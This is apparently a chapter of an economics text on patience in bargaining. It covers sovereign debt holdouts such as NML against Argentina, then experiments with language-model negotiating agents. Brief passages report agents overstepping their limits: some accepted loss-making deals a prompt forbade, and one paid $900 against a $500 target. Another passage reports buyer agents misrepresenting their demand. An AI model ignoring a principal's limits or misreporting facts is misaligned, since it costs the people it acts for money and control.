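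In 2005, Argentina offered an exchange in which creditors lost about three quarters of the value of their claims, and it tried to convince them that they would never get a better offer. Pitchford and Wright (2010), in *Holdouts in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, recount that it told American regulators it would not pay holdouts and passed a "Padlock Law" against reopening the exchange. But a government can't easily bind itself with a law it can change, and Argentina made a new offer in 2010. By the end of the second exchange, the holders of more than 90% of the debt had accepted one of the two offers.

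NML refused both offers. For years, it and other holdouts won judgments but collected little. Creditors tried to seize an Argentine naval ship and dinosaur fossils on show in Europe, but courts rejected most of these attempts.

NML then invoked the old bonds' *pari passu* clause, which promised equal treatment with Argentina's other debts. In December 2011, a federal court in New York ruled that Argentina had to rank NML's bonds at least equally with its other debts. In February 2012, it ordered Argentina not to pay the creditors who had accepted the exchange unless it also paid NML. The order covered the banks that handled the payments, so Argentina couldn't simply ignore it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in October 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014. Argentina still refused to pay NML, so the order kept it from paying the exchange creditors, and it defaulted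 again in July 2014.

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, and his government settled within months. The holdouts received more than $10 billion, nearly three times the original principal. About half of Elliott's $2.42 billion came from floating-rate notes that made up only a fifth of its principal. The interest rate on these notes froze at 101% a year when they matured in 2005, and Argentina owed interest at that rate until it paid.

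### How much of this was patience

NML had to be patient to get this money. Vegas Game, an Italian company, bought Argentine bonds at almost the same price, 31 cents, but it sued in 2006 and gave up in 2009, having gained nothing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Vegas Game held only about $2.4 million of bonds and Elliott spent more than $100 million on legal and other expenses. Not every patient creditor was paid in 2016, either. Schumacher and colleagues count 50 institutional creditors or groups that sued over the 2001 default. By the end of 2016, 26 of these cases had ended in settlements and 23 were still open.

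The low purchase price roughly doubled Elliott's annual return. Turning $177 million into $2.42 billion over 14 years is a return of about 20% a year, or 19% after $100 million of expenses spread evenly over the period. If Elliott had paid face value, it would have earned about 10% a year before expenses. But the low price didn't make Argentina pay more. An original bondholder with the same bonds, lawyers and patience could have demanded the same settlement.

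The court order probably mattered more than another few years of waiting would have. NML had been in court for eight years without a settlement when the order raised Argentina's cost of delay. After that, Argentina couldn't refuse to pay NML without also defaulting on creditors it wanted to pay. This is like Mohan raising Aruna's cost of delay instead of becoming more patient himself.

Even so, Argentina held out for four more years, including more than a year in default, and settled only after the government changed. The new government wanted to borrow abroad again, so it had more to lose by waiting. We don't know when the old government would have given in, and we can't tell from a single case how much of the $2.42 billion came from each cause.

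Elliott's earlier dispute with Peru was much shorter. In 1996, Elliott bought Peruvian debt with a face value of $20.7 million for $11.3 million. In September 2000, it used the equal-treatment argument to block an interest payment on Peru's restructured bonds, and Peru quickly paid it about $58 million, roughly five times the purchase price. The payment let Peru avoid a default on all its restructured bonds. The same tactic led to a second default in Argentina because the country also faced many other holdouts with billions of dollars in claims.

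Other governments facing holdouts have also had trouble borrowing. In data that Schumacher and colleagues collected for 1980 to 2010, governments of developing countries sold bonds abroad in 14% of normal years, but in only 2 of the 140 country-years when creditors were trying to seize their assets. Countries in such disputes are often in economic trouble anyway, but after allowing for differences in debt, growth and other conditions, the researchers still found that seizure attempts lowered the chance of foreign borrowing by about 24 percentage points. Companies in the same countries could still borrow, which suggests that the lawsuits were part of the problem.

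### Do holdouts usually profit?

Elliott's successes are famous partly because they were so large. Schumacher and colleagues searched US and British court records and found 158 disputes between institutional creditors and 34 governments, begun between 1976 and 2010. The median claim was only $12 million. Lawsuits accompanied about 5% of debt restructurings in the 1980s and 30% to 50% after 2000.

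| Outcome by the end of 2016 | Number of disputes |
|---|---|
| Settled out of court | 85 |
| Government paid the judgment in full | 10 |
| Creditor's case failed | 14 |
| Still open | 26 |
| Unknown | 23 |

Few cases failed outright, but most of the settlement terms are secret, so we don't know how many made money. A settlement can be a defeat for the creditor. LNC Investments bought $26.3 million of Nicaraguan debt for $1.1 million in 1986 and won a judgment of $86.9 million in 1999. Ten years later, it settled as part of a debt relief programme, probably for the same 4.5 cents on the dollar as other creditors. That would be a gain of 7% over more than 20 years, before legal costs. Creditors who sued Liberia won $18.4 million in court and, after eight years, settled for no more than 3% of the debt's face value.

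Suppose a lawsuit takes eight years, a success returns five times the purchase price, and a failure returns only that price, roughly as in Nicaragua. A fund that wants to earn 15% a year must succeed slightly more than half the time, and more often than that to cover its legal fees. The available records don't show whether holdouts do this well. Specialised funds have filed about two thirds of new cases since 2000, so their managers presumably expect to profit, but they could be overestimating their chances after reading about the successes in Argentina and Peru.

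These funds wait longer than other creditors. Five years after suing, about 70% of them were still in court, compared with about 35% of banks and other plaintiffs. They were also twice as likely to try to seize assets, so if they earn more, patience may not be the reason.

### Why restructurings take years

Most restructurings are slow even without a famous holdout. *Recovery Before Redemption* (Benjamin and Wright, 2009) covers 90 defaults, in which negotiations took almost eight years on average. A 2013 version puts the average at over eight years and creditors' losses at about half the value of their claims. Governments typically left default with at least as much debt, relative to the size of their economies, as when they entered it.

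Benjamin and Wright argue that both sides may prefer to wait until the government is less likely to default again, because new bonds are worth little while that risk is high. A long negotiation is therefore not proof of a war of attrition. The average would also be shorter if it included deals that governments reached before defaulting. Asonuma and Trebesch found in *Sovereign Debt Restructurings* that these made up 38% of deals between 1978 and 2010, and that they were quicker and had smaller haircuts.

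Pitchford and Wright attribute the delay to competition among creditors to settle last. Suppose a government will gain $100 million once it has settled with two creditors, and each creditor, when it bargains, gets a fifth of whatever is left. The last to settle gets $20 million. The first bargains over the remaining $80 million and gets $16 million. Both would rather be last, so they are in a war of attrition over $4 million. At a discount rate of 5%, waiting a year for the $16 million costs a creditor $0.8 million, so each settles at a rate of 0.8/4 = 0.2 a year, and the first settlement takes two and a half years on average.

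Pitchford and Wright's model predicts a delay of 6.1 years when there are 15 creditors and holdouts earn 10% more than those who settle early. This is close to the six-year median in Benjamin and Wright's data. But the 10% figure is based mainly on American corporate debt, and a figure of 20% would have given a delay of almost 12 years, so the match only weakly supports the theory.

There is some evidence that patience affects the terms. Pitchford and Wright note that the banks shortest of cash settled first in the 1980s. Asonuma and Joo (2017), in *Sovereign Debt Restructurings*, found that when creditors' own economies were growing fast, restructurings took longer and ended with smaller haircuts. Creditors who are doing well can wait more easily. However, growth in creditors' economies may also help the debtor's exports, in which case the government could afford to pay more.

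### Letting a majority decide

A collective action clause lets a large majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of everyone. According to New Rules for Global Finance's *Contractual Approach*, about 30% of emerging-market government bonds had such clauses at the end of 2002, and nearly all new ones did by the first half of 2005. Euro-area countries have had to include them since 2013.

The older clauses require a separate vote for each bond, usually with a 75% majority, so a fund can buy a blocking share of a single bond. In a $200 million bond, just over a quarter of the votes would cost about $15 million at 30 cents on the dollar. If the government could instead hold one vote across $20 billion of bonds, a blocking share would cost about $1.5 billion at the same price.

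Greece's restructuring in 2012 shows how much the voting rule matters. Votes on more than half of its foreign-law bonds with the older clauses fell short of the required majority, and the holders of €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds stayed out. Greece has been repaying them in full, which is close to the immediate concession that some models of attrition predict. Greece also passed a law that let a two-thirds majority across all its domestic-law bonds bind every holder, and none of them avoided the restructuring.

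*Restructuring Sovereign Bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2021) compares 418 bonds from 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. After the votes, the share of holdouts was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in bonds with collective action clauses than in those without. The clauses made little difference to how many holders accepted at first, so they seem to work by binding holders who refuse rather than by persuading them. The paper also simulates different voting rules for Argentina, Uruguay and Greece, and only a single vote across all the bonds would have brought in every holder. These simulations can't show how funds would have changed their purchases under a different rule.

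In 2020, Argentina and Ecuador used clauses that combine votes across bonds, a method that *The Aggregation Dilemma* analyses. Holders of about 94% of Argentina's eligible bonds agreed to the exchange, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to about 99%. That share was much higher than in Argentina's 2005 exchange, though the 2020 offer was also more generous.

Such clauses may not make restructurings faster. In Pitchford and Wright's model, creditors who know they will all get the same terms have no reason to hold out for better ones, but each would rather let someone else pay for the negotiations. The clauses in the model cut delay by 64% in simple cases, where negotiating costs are about 1% of the debt, but more than double it in complicated cases, where the costs are 3.5% and fall mostly on one lead creditor.

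The clauses also can't bind creditors who hold other kinds of debt. In 2017, Commisimpex, a company that had been pursuing the Republic of Congo over unpaid debts for about 20 years, got a New York court to freeze an interest payment to the country's bondholders. This put Congo in default on bonds it was trying to pay.

A statute could cover every kind of debt. In the early 2000s, the International Monetary Fund proposed a system that would have paused lawsuits against governments, much as bankruptcy does for companies, but its members never adopted it. Britain passed a narrower law in 2010 to protect poor countries that were receiving debt relief. One argument against going further is that the pain of default discourages governments from borrowing too much. Pitchford and Wright (2007), in *Restructuring the Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism*, weigh this benefit against the harm done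 by long disputes.

Puerto Rico, a US territory, gives some idea of what a pause on lawsuits does. Congress imposed one in a 2016 law so that the island could negotiate over more than $70 billion of bonds. The island and its creditors failed to agree, and the pause expired in early May 2017. Within 36 hours, creditors had filed more than a dozen lawsuits. The board overseeing Puerto Rico's finances then began a form of bankruptcy under the same law, which froze the lawsuits again.

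## Language-model agents bargaining with each other

Researchers can tell each language-model agent how patient to be, have the same pair bargain many times, and change one number between runs. This is close to rerunning a negotiation with a different discount rate, which is impossible with a real dispute such as Elliott Management's fight with Argentina.

Early experiments specified the agents' patience in words instead of numbers. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item that cost the seller $1,000 and was worth $2,000 to $2,900 to the buyer. Both agents knew these figures, and the seller always made the first offer. In some runs both agents were told to be patient, and in others they were told that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

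The researchers then inferred discount factors from the prices. If both players have the same discount factor δ, Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, so a larger share for the seller implies that both players are less patient. Busy sellers got about 78%, which implies a discount factor of 0.28, and patient sellers got about 63%, which implies 0.59.

The prompt clearly changed the prices, but the inferred discount factors are doubtful because a buyer told to accept a slightly worse price may simply have obeyed. When the researchers hid the buyer's valuation from the seller, busy agents split the surplus about equally, so the seller's advantage had also depended on knowing that valuation. Because both agents always got the same patience prompt, the experiment couldn't test whether the more patient side wins.

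### Nine models with stated discount factors

Liang and Xu did test this, in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they never agree. The prompt gives each agent both sides' discount factors and the formula for applying them.

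In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model played against itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 1.25. In equilibrium, a buyer who goes first settles immediately. When the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two.

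| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 |

The more patient side gained when the difference in patience was large, but by much less than the theory predicts. Lowering the seller's discount factor to 0.4 raised the buyer's share by 19 points instead of the predicted 40. Lowering the buyer's to 0.4 reduced its share by 11 points instead of the predicted 38. Lowering the buyer's to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely changed.

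People also stay close to equal splits, but the models seem to have responded more to patience than the students in the shrinking-sum experiments did. The games were different, so the comparison is rough. The models were also given the payoff formula and could do the arithmetic.

Some agents tended towards equal splits less than others. When the three providers' strongest models played each other, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 81% of the surplus, fairly close to the predicted 91%. But an impatient buyer facing a patient seller still got 46%, rather than the predicted 13%, so the patient seller got only slightly more than half.

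Liang and Xu consider four factors that might explain how agents divided the surplus: stated patience, the model's capability, the buyer's demand and who goes first. Together, these factors explain only 15% of the variation. Stated patience accounts for 90% of that 15%, or about 14% of the total variation.

Some of the remainder is chance, since the same two agents can reach different deals under identical conditions, and some comes from the models' provider, which wasn't one of the four factors. In self-play, buyers averaged 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's. The 30-point gap between Alibaba and OpenAI is about as large as the gap between the best and worst pairs of discount factors for the buyer. Stated patience therefore strongly influenced the division, but it isn't enough to predict a single deal with much confidence.

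### What the extra rounds cost

Liang and Xu found that the agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting and 66.2% after. The total loss of about 34% includes the effects of bad contracts and failed deals as well as delay, and it ranges from 25% to 39% depending on the two discount factors.

The paper's main estimate of the loss from delay is 21% to 34% of the surplus, which matches the difference between the amounts captured before and after discounting. A third measure counts only the rounds beyond the predicted 1.25, and gives a loss of about 20% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 48% at 0.7. All three measures use the discount factors in the prompt, but the rounds took only seconds. The figures therefore measure how well the agents played the game they were given, and a real firm's losses could be far smaller.

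More capable models wrote better contracts but did not settle faster. On average, the strongest model from each provider captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting and took 3.25 rounds, while the weakest captured 91.0% and took 2.75. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% before discounting, but it took 3.75 rounds, which left only 51% after discounting. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more computation for reasoning shortened its negotiations without changing the split.

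Private information caused some of the delay. Sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the quantities that suit the two types of buyer. In theory, they should have made an offer designed for the high-demand buyer and let the low-demand buyer refuse it.

High-demand buyers also have a reason to pose as low-demand ones, because a seller who thinks there is less to gain will ask for less. Liang and Xu used another language model to classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning. By its classification, high-demand buyers misrepresented their type in about 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for low-demand buyers. But high-demand buyers did so least often, in 9% of turns, when they were much less patient than the seller. The theory predicts the most misrepresentation in that case, because an impatient buyer has the most to lose from revealing how much it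 stands to gain. The agents' bluffing seems to have reflected a buyer's general incentive to hide high demand, but not how that incentive depends on patience.

In these games, the agents always knew each other's discount factors. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of economic games for language models, disclosed them in some games and hid them in others. Thirteen models played 33,700 bargaining games, with each side's discount factor ranging from 0.8 to 1.

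Keeping each side's patience private should make bargaining slower and more wasteful, if it has any effect. Here, hiding the discount factors raised the agents' combined share of the surplus by roughly one to three points. It also made the splits more equal, by about three to four points on a scale where an equal split scores 100 and a 60–40 split scores 96. Perhaps agents who could see a rival's impatience asked for more, and the rivals refused. This is only a guess, because average efficiency and fairness don't measure which side asked for more.

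An example in *GLEE* also shows how easily we can misjudge an agent's use of patience. Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Both know that waiting costs Alice nothing and costs Bob 10% a round. Alice asks for $900, Bob refuses and proposes an equal split, and Alice accepts. She is right to accept, though she may seem to have wasted her patience. Bob would make the offer in the tenth round, and backward induction from there gives Alice only $410 at the start. By the second round, she should accept anything above $344. Ten rounds are too few for her patience to outweigh Bob's advantage from making the last offer.

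### Telling an agent how patient to be

In Rubinstein's model, one discount factor describes both how much a side loses by waiting and how it bargains. The two can differ when a person or firm, the principal, delegates the bargaining to an AI agent. Liang and Xu use "economic patience" for the principal's actual loss from delay and "strategic patience" for the discount factor the principal tells the agent to act on. A firm that needs parts by Friday can't easily change its economic patience, but it can change its agent's strategic patience by editing the prompt.

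If agents bargained as Rubinstein's theory predicts, the principal should always choose the highest possible value, because a tougher agent would not delay agreement. Real agents take several rounds to agree, which makes the choice harder.

Liang and Xu compared instructed discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, keeping the other side at 0.9. They valued each deal at the principal's real discount factor. The table shows which instruction gave each model its best average result.

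| Principal's real δ | When the agent sells | When the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The true value for all nine models | The true value for four, less patience for five |
| 0.7 | More patience for seven, the true value for two | The true value for four, more patience for three, less for two |

Exaggerating patience helped mainly sellers who were somewhat impatient. No similarly simple rule held for buyers. A patient buyer using GPT-4o-mini gained an average of $278 by instructing it to act as if its patience were 0.7 instead of 0.9, and one using GPT-5-mini gained $234. These gains were 18% and 15% of the available surplus, which averaged about $1,560.

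Faster settlement partly explains how a buyer could gain by appearing less patient. In the earlier table, buyers with a discount factor of 0.7 got almost exactly the same share as buyers at 0.9, and they settled 0.3 rounds sooner. For a principal whose real discount factor is 0.9, that saves about 3% of the deal's value. This is much too small to explain the gains with the two OpenAI models, which must also have come from reaching more deals or getting better terms.

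A firm should be cautious about copying these settings. The researchers picked the best of three values after seeing the results, so some of the apparent gains are probably luck, although they confirmed in tests that the instruction affected payoffs. A more serious problem is that they disclosed the instruction to the other side in the prompt. In a real negotiation, the other side can't read an agent's prompt, and it has no more reason to believe an agent that claims to be patient than to believe Mohan when he says he is in no hurry.

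The other firm can edit its prompt too. Liang and Xu didn't study what happens when both principals choose strategically, but if both instruct their agents to act at 0.9, neither has an advantage. That pair of values produced the longest negotiations in the main experiment.

An instruction also helps only if the agent follows it. The prompt forbade agents to accept a deal at a loss, yet among the weakest models, 19% of agreements left one side with a loss. The strongest models never accepted a loss in self-play. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a simulated buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent paid $900. Schelling's tactic of sending an agent with a fixed maximum price won't work with an AI agent that sometimes ignores its limit, unless other software blocks purchases above it.

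### Patience or losing track of time

Discounting by the round suits a language model because it can count rounds in the transcript, whereas minutes are harder to track. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including the salary, signing bonus and start date, within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up as much time as it would take to say at ordinary speed. Both agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model used in ChatGPT at the time.

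| Limit on the talks | Pairs that reached a deal |
|---|---|
| Minutes, stated once at the start | 4% |
| Minutes, with the seconds left shown at every turn | 32% |
| Five to nine messages, with no time limit | About 99% |

The agents in the first row turned down offer after offer until time ran out and they lost the deal, which would look extremely stubborn to an observer. A patient bargainer holds out because it loses little by waiting, whereas here one more refusal could lose the whole deal. The payoffs were the same in all three versions, so an agent that was deliberately holding out for more should also have done so under a limit on messages.

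They also had enough time to agree. An average message took about 37 seconds to "speak", so five messages took just over three minutes, and agents with a limit of five messages reached a deal 99% of the time. Showing agents a clock made them more willing to accept offers, but did not make their own offers more generous on average. Adjusted for the length of the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with a clock.

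In another version, the agents saw a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act urgently, but they didn't see how much time was left. These agents reached even more deals than those with the countdown. Some of the failures may therefore have come from agents not acting on the deadline, even when they could have estimated how close it was.

The researchers also tried telling the agents to work out the remaining time themselves. This raised the agreement rate from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43% to 56% for GPT-4.1, but slightly reduced it for GPT-5-mini, from 16% to 14%. The running clock made a statistically clear difference in five of the ten model configurations. Some of the others, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly ever reached a deal with or without the clock, so the test can't show whether time was their main difficulty.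 Newer models may well do better.

An agent that has lost track of time may settle if someone reminds it of the deadline, but one that is holding out on purpose has already taken the deadline into account and will probably need a better offer.

These failed talks are also the closest the experiments come to a war of attrition, since both agents held out and both lost. But unlike the two shopkeepers, the agents could have proposed a compromise at any time. None of these studies makes two models pay to compete for a prize they can't divide, so we can't tell whether the model with lower costs would outlast its rival or give up first. There is only weak evidence that a stated cost of delay makes models stop sooner. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting from the prompt, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

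### Provider, capability and manner

Two agents with the same instructions can get very different results. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different providers, Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini in either role. Swapping their roles changed the buyer's share by 17 points, about half the effect of patience in the same kind of comparison.

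Some of these differences come from how long a model holds out. Gemini-3-Pro earned $587 on average when it sold to Qwen3-Max, after 4.7 rounds. When they swapped roles, Qwen3-Max earned $315 after 2.35 rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, those deals are worth roughly $400 and $270 at the start. At 0.4, they are worth about $20 and $90. This conversion is crude because the averages cover games with different discount factors, but it suggests that a tough agent that suits a patient firm can be a poor choice for one in a hurry.

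A well-designed agent would bargain harder when it is the patient side, and some of these models did so better than others. As a buyer, Gemini-3-Pro raised its price by $7.60 a unit when the seller was the patient side, but by only $2.10 when it was the patient side. Qwen3-Max raised its price by about $6 in every case.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found similar rigidity in four small OpenAI models. Each played both sides of a house sale 100 times, with the house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. The models opened near one end of the range of possible agreements and moved towards a fixed point, whatever their leverage, while human negotiators adapted smoothly to the situation. This pattern fits Qwen3-Max's behaviour better than Gemini-3-Pro's, so it is probably not a general property of language models.

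An agent's manner also affects how well it does, at least when agents can write freely. Vaccaro and colleagues, in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then played more than 180,000 negotiations. The researchers rated the agents on dominance and on warmth, meaning friendliness and trustworthiness. Warmer agents got better outcomes, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan.

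A patient agent can be friendly while refusing to move. Entrants who tried to win by toughness alone apparently gave up something valuable. Words matter less when the terms are numerical and the payoffs are explicit. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average split barely changed. Among the exceptions was GPT-5-mini, whose share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51% without messages.

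Outside the laboratory, the evidence on how much the choice of model matters is mixed. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. According to the Stanford account, using a weaker agent costs around 2% of the price in retail negotiations. Shapira and colleagues found no model that was best against every opponent. In December 2026, Yale University promoted an analysis of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, but the announcement did not name the models or the winner (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026).

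In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This seems to contradict Liang and Xu on the importance of instructions, but the two results may be compatible. Liang and Xu's discount factor was part of the payoff the agent had to maximise, and the other side knew it. An instruction that changes only how an agent haggles gives the other side much less reason to concede.

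## People bargaining with AI agents

Patience gains people little in laboratory bargaining, partly because they care about fairness, but they may care less about being fair to a machine. If so, a person facing an AI agent might bargain more as Rubinstein's theory predicts, and differences in patience would matter more.

### The three-round game against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues tested this with 78 students at the University of Osaka in March 2026. The students played the three-round game solved earlier, in which the discount factors are 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2, and the theory predicts a split of 84 to 16. Each student played ten games, with a random role in each, and earned 40 yen per point from one of them.

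A third of the students bargained with each other. Another third faced OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The rest also faced GPT-5.4, but its earnings could go to another participant. The students who faced GPT-5.4 knew which model they were playing.

| | Against a person | Against the AI | Against an AI whose earnings could go to a person |
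|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Games settled in the first round | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered a person. This difference is only about a seventh of the gap between 41.7 and the predicted 16. Of the 390 opening offers people made, one was exactly 16 and one was lower. Experience had a larger effect than the type of opponent, since offers fell by almost a point per game in every group.

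When people made the first offer to another person, they got 57.5% of the total payoff on average. Against the AI they got 62.4%, still far below 84%.

People settled no later with the AI than with each other. Games lasted an average of 1.31 rounds between people and 1.22 with the AI, counting each failed game as four rounds, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI's earnings could go to a person, the average was 1.10 rounds, significantly lower than with the ordinary AI.

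### Why people offered the AI less

The obvious explanation is that students cared less about fairness when facing the AI, and their own accounts fit this. Those who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and were less likely to say they had rejected unfair offers or retaliated against them.

But a student who cared only about points would also have offered the AI much more than 16, because GPT-5.4 refused low offers. Fu and colleagues tested each possible opening offer on the model 100 times. When it refused, it usually proposed giving the other player 60 points in the second round, which were worth 36 after discounting. We can use these figures to estimate what each offer would earn the person making it.

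| Offer to the AI | Chance that it accepts | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |
| 50 | About 100% | 50 |

The best offers were in the mid to high thirties, close to the 38 that people made. An offer of 16 would nearly always have failed. The students may therefore have been responding sensibly to this opponent instead of moving towards the theory's prediction.

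GPT-5.4 didn't follow the theory either. It refused a student's opening offer in 41 games, and in 40 of them it countered with an offer that was worth less to it than the one it had refused. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in people.

When the AI made the first offer, it proposed 40 points for the student in 253 of 260 games. Player 2 can't gain by refusing that much, yet students in the ordinary AI games refused 18 times, so some people still gave up points to reject a machine's offer.

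In the last five games, students became less likely to refuse low offers from the AI than from another person. They saw the same offer of 40 nearly every time and may have learned that refusing it didn't help, so the change doesn't necessarily show that they were yielding to an opponent that never tires.

We can't tell from the game whether people yield because an AI can wait. The discount factors were set by role, so the AI was exactly as patient as a person in the same role, and every game ended within minutes. The more patient player also made both the first and last offers, so we can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of moving first. If people do care less about fairness towards an AI, patience might influence the split more, but testing that would require at least one more pair of discount factors.

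### When someone gains from the AI's earnings

In the third group, participants had an equal chance of being paid for their own points or for the points an AI in the same role had earned against someone else, so whatever a student conceded to the AI might go to another student. Responders accepted 98% of low offers under this rule and 86% without it, but proposers were no more generous. Fu and colleagues suggest that refusing an unfair offer feels different when it might cost another person money. The rise in acceptance is more striking because students' own points counted only half the time, so refusing lost them less money on average.

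The evidence that students understood the rule is weaker. The instructions never said outright that the AI's points could go to another participant. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 students said they had known this, but the question included that information. Fifteen said the rule hadn't affected their decisions much.

A much larger experiment found no clear benefit from saying that an AI acts for someone. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States divided 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players "AI", although every player was a person.

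In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). The earnings gap was £0.16 when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as a person's delegate. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

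The two experiments may not conflict. The benefit in Osaka came entirely from responders, who could see that refusing might hurt someone. Proposers gave no more in either study. In the larger experiment, most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that the "AI" players joined, and 29% came from other players leaving them out.

Evidence on how people respond to an AI's offers is also mixed. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people rejected unfavourable offers more often from an AI than from a person. They also cite work by Erlei and colleagues (2022) in which many responders preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money.

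In the three-player game, each point lost all its value over two minutes, at the same rate for everyone, so no player had an advantage in patience. Judging by the value of a point when they settled, players with either label reached agreement after about 22 seconds.

### Who gets the better deal

Other experiments have compared how much people and models earn. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, to play against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the games where two players divide a sum that shrinks with delay, the results depended heavily on who moved first. After adjusting for differences between games, people who made the first offer earned about 7 percentage points more than Gemini did in that role, and more than any of the 13 models tested. People who moved second earned 17 points less than Gemini did in that role, and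 less than any other model.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the first number people see influences them too much. When the model moved first, its opening offer correlated at 0.63 with its final payoff, compared with 0.18 when a person moved first. However, people who accept the opening offer immediately would produce the same pattern, whether out of anchoring, impatience or boredom.

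These players had a reason to hurry. Their basic pay worked out at $6 an hour, or 10 cents a minute, and the sample instructions give the average bonus as 15 cents a game. Another minute of haggling could gain a person less than the minute was worth, while Gemini had no such reason to hurry. But people who moved first were under the same time pressure, and they did well. People also earned less than every model when haggling over a price in games where delay didn't reduce the gains, so impatience is probably not the whole explanation.

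Many players also missed the stated cost of delay. At the end of each bargaining game, the researchers asked how quickly the money had lost value, and they excluded from the results the 23% of respondents who got it wrong. People who don't notice how much delay costs can hardly use a difference in patience to their advantage.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, in which business students at the end of a negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a free-form chat of up to six rounds. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus across 68 deals over the price of a property. The students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from playing the buyer.

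The other case was a job offer with seven issues, including salary and start date. The students had just had coaching on this kind of negotiation, and played both roles. They got 53.8% of the surplus across 40 deals, which was not significantly different from an equal split. GPT-5 was better at haggling over a single number but had no clear advantage when the two sides could trade one issue for another. Neither case penalized delay except through the six-round limit, so these results measure bargaining skill rather than patience.

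In a third case, people negotiated only with people, and models only with models. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated a different job offer and achieved 87% of the possible joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. The agents were better at finding deals that suited both sides, but we can't tell from this comparison how either would do against the other.

In *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, most results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two could exchange only structured offers. Perhaps retailers conceded more because the risk worried them, or because they had no chance to argue.

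### Do people think an AI can outwait them?

People already negotiate with AI agents at work and when shopping. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals, and *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) notes that buyers use them for non-critical purchases. The clothing retailer ASOS has used a haggling bot called Nibble, and sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, can use a bargaining agent.

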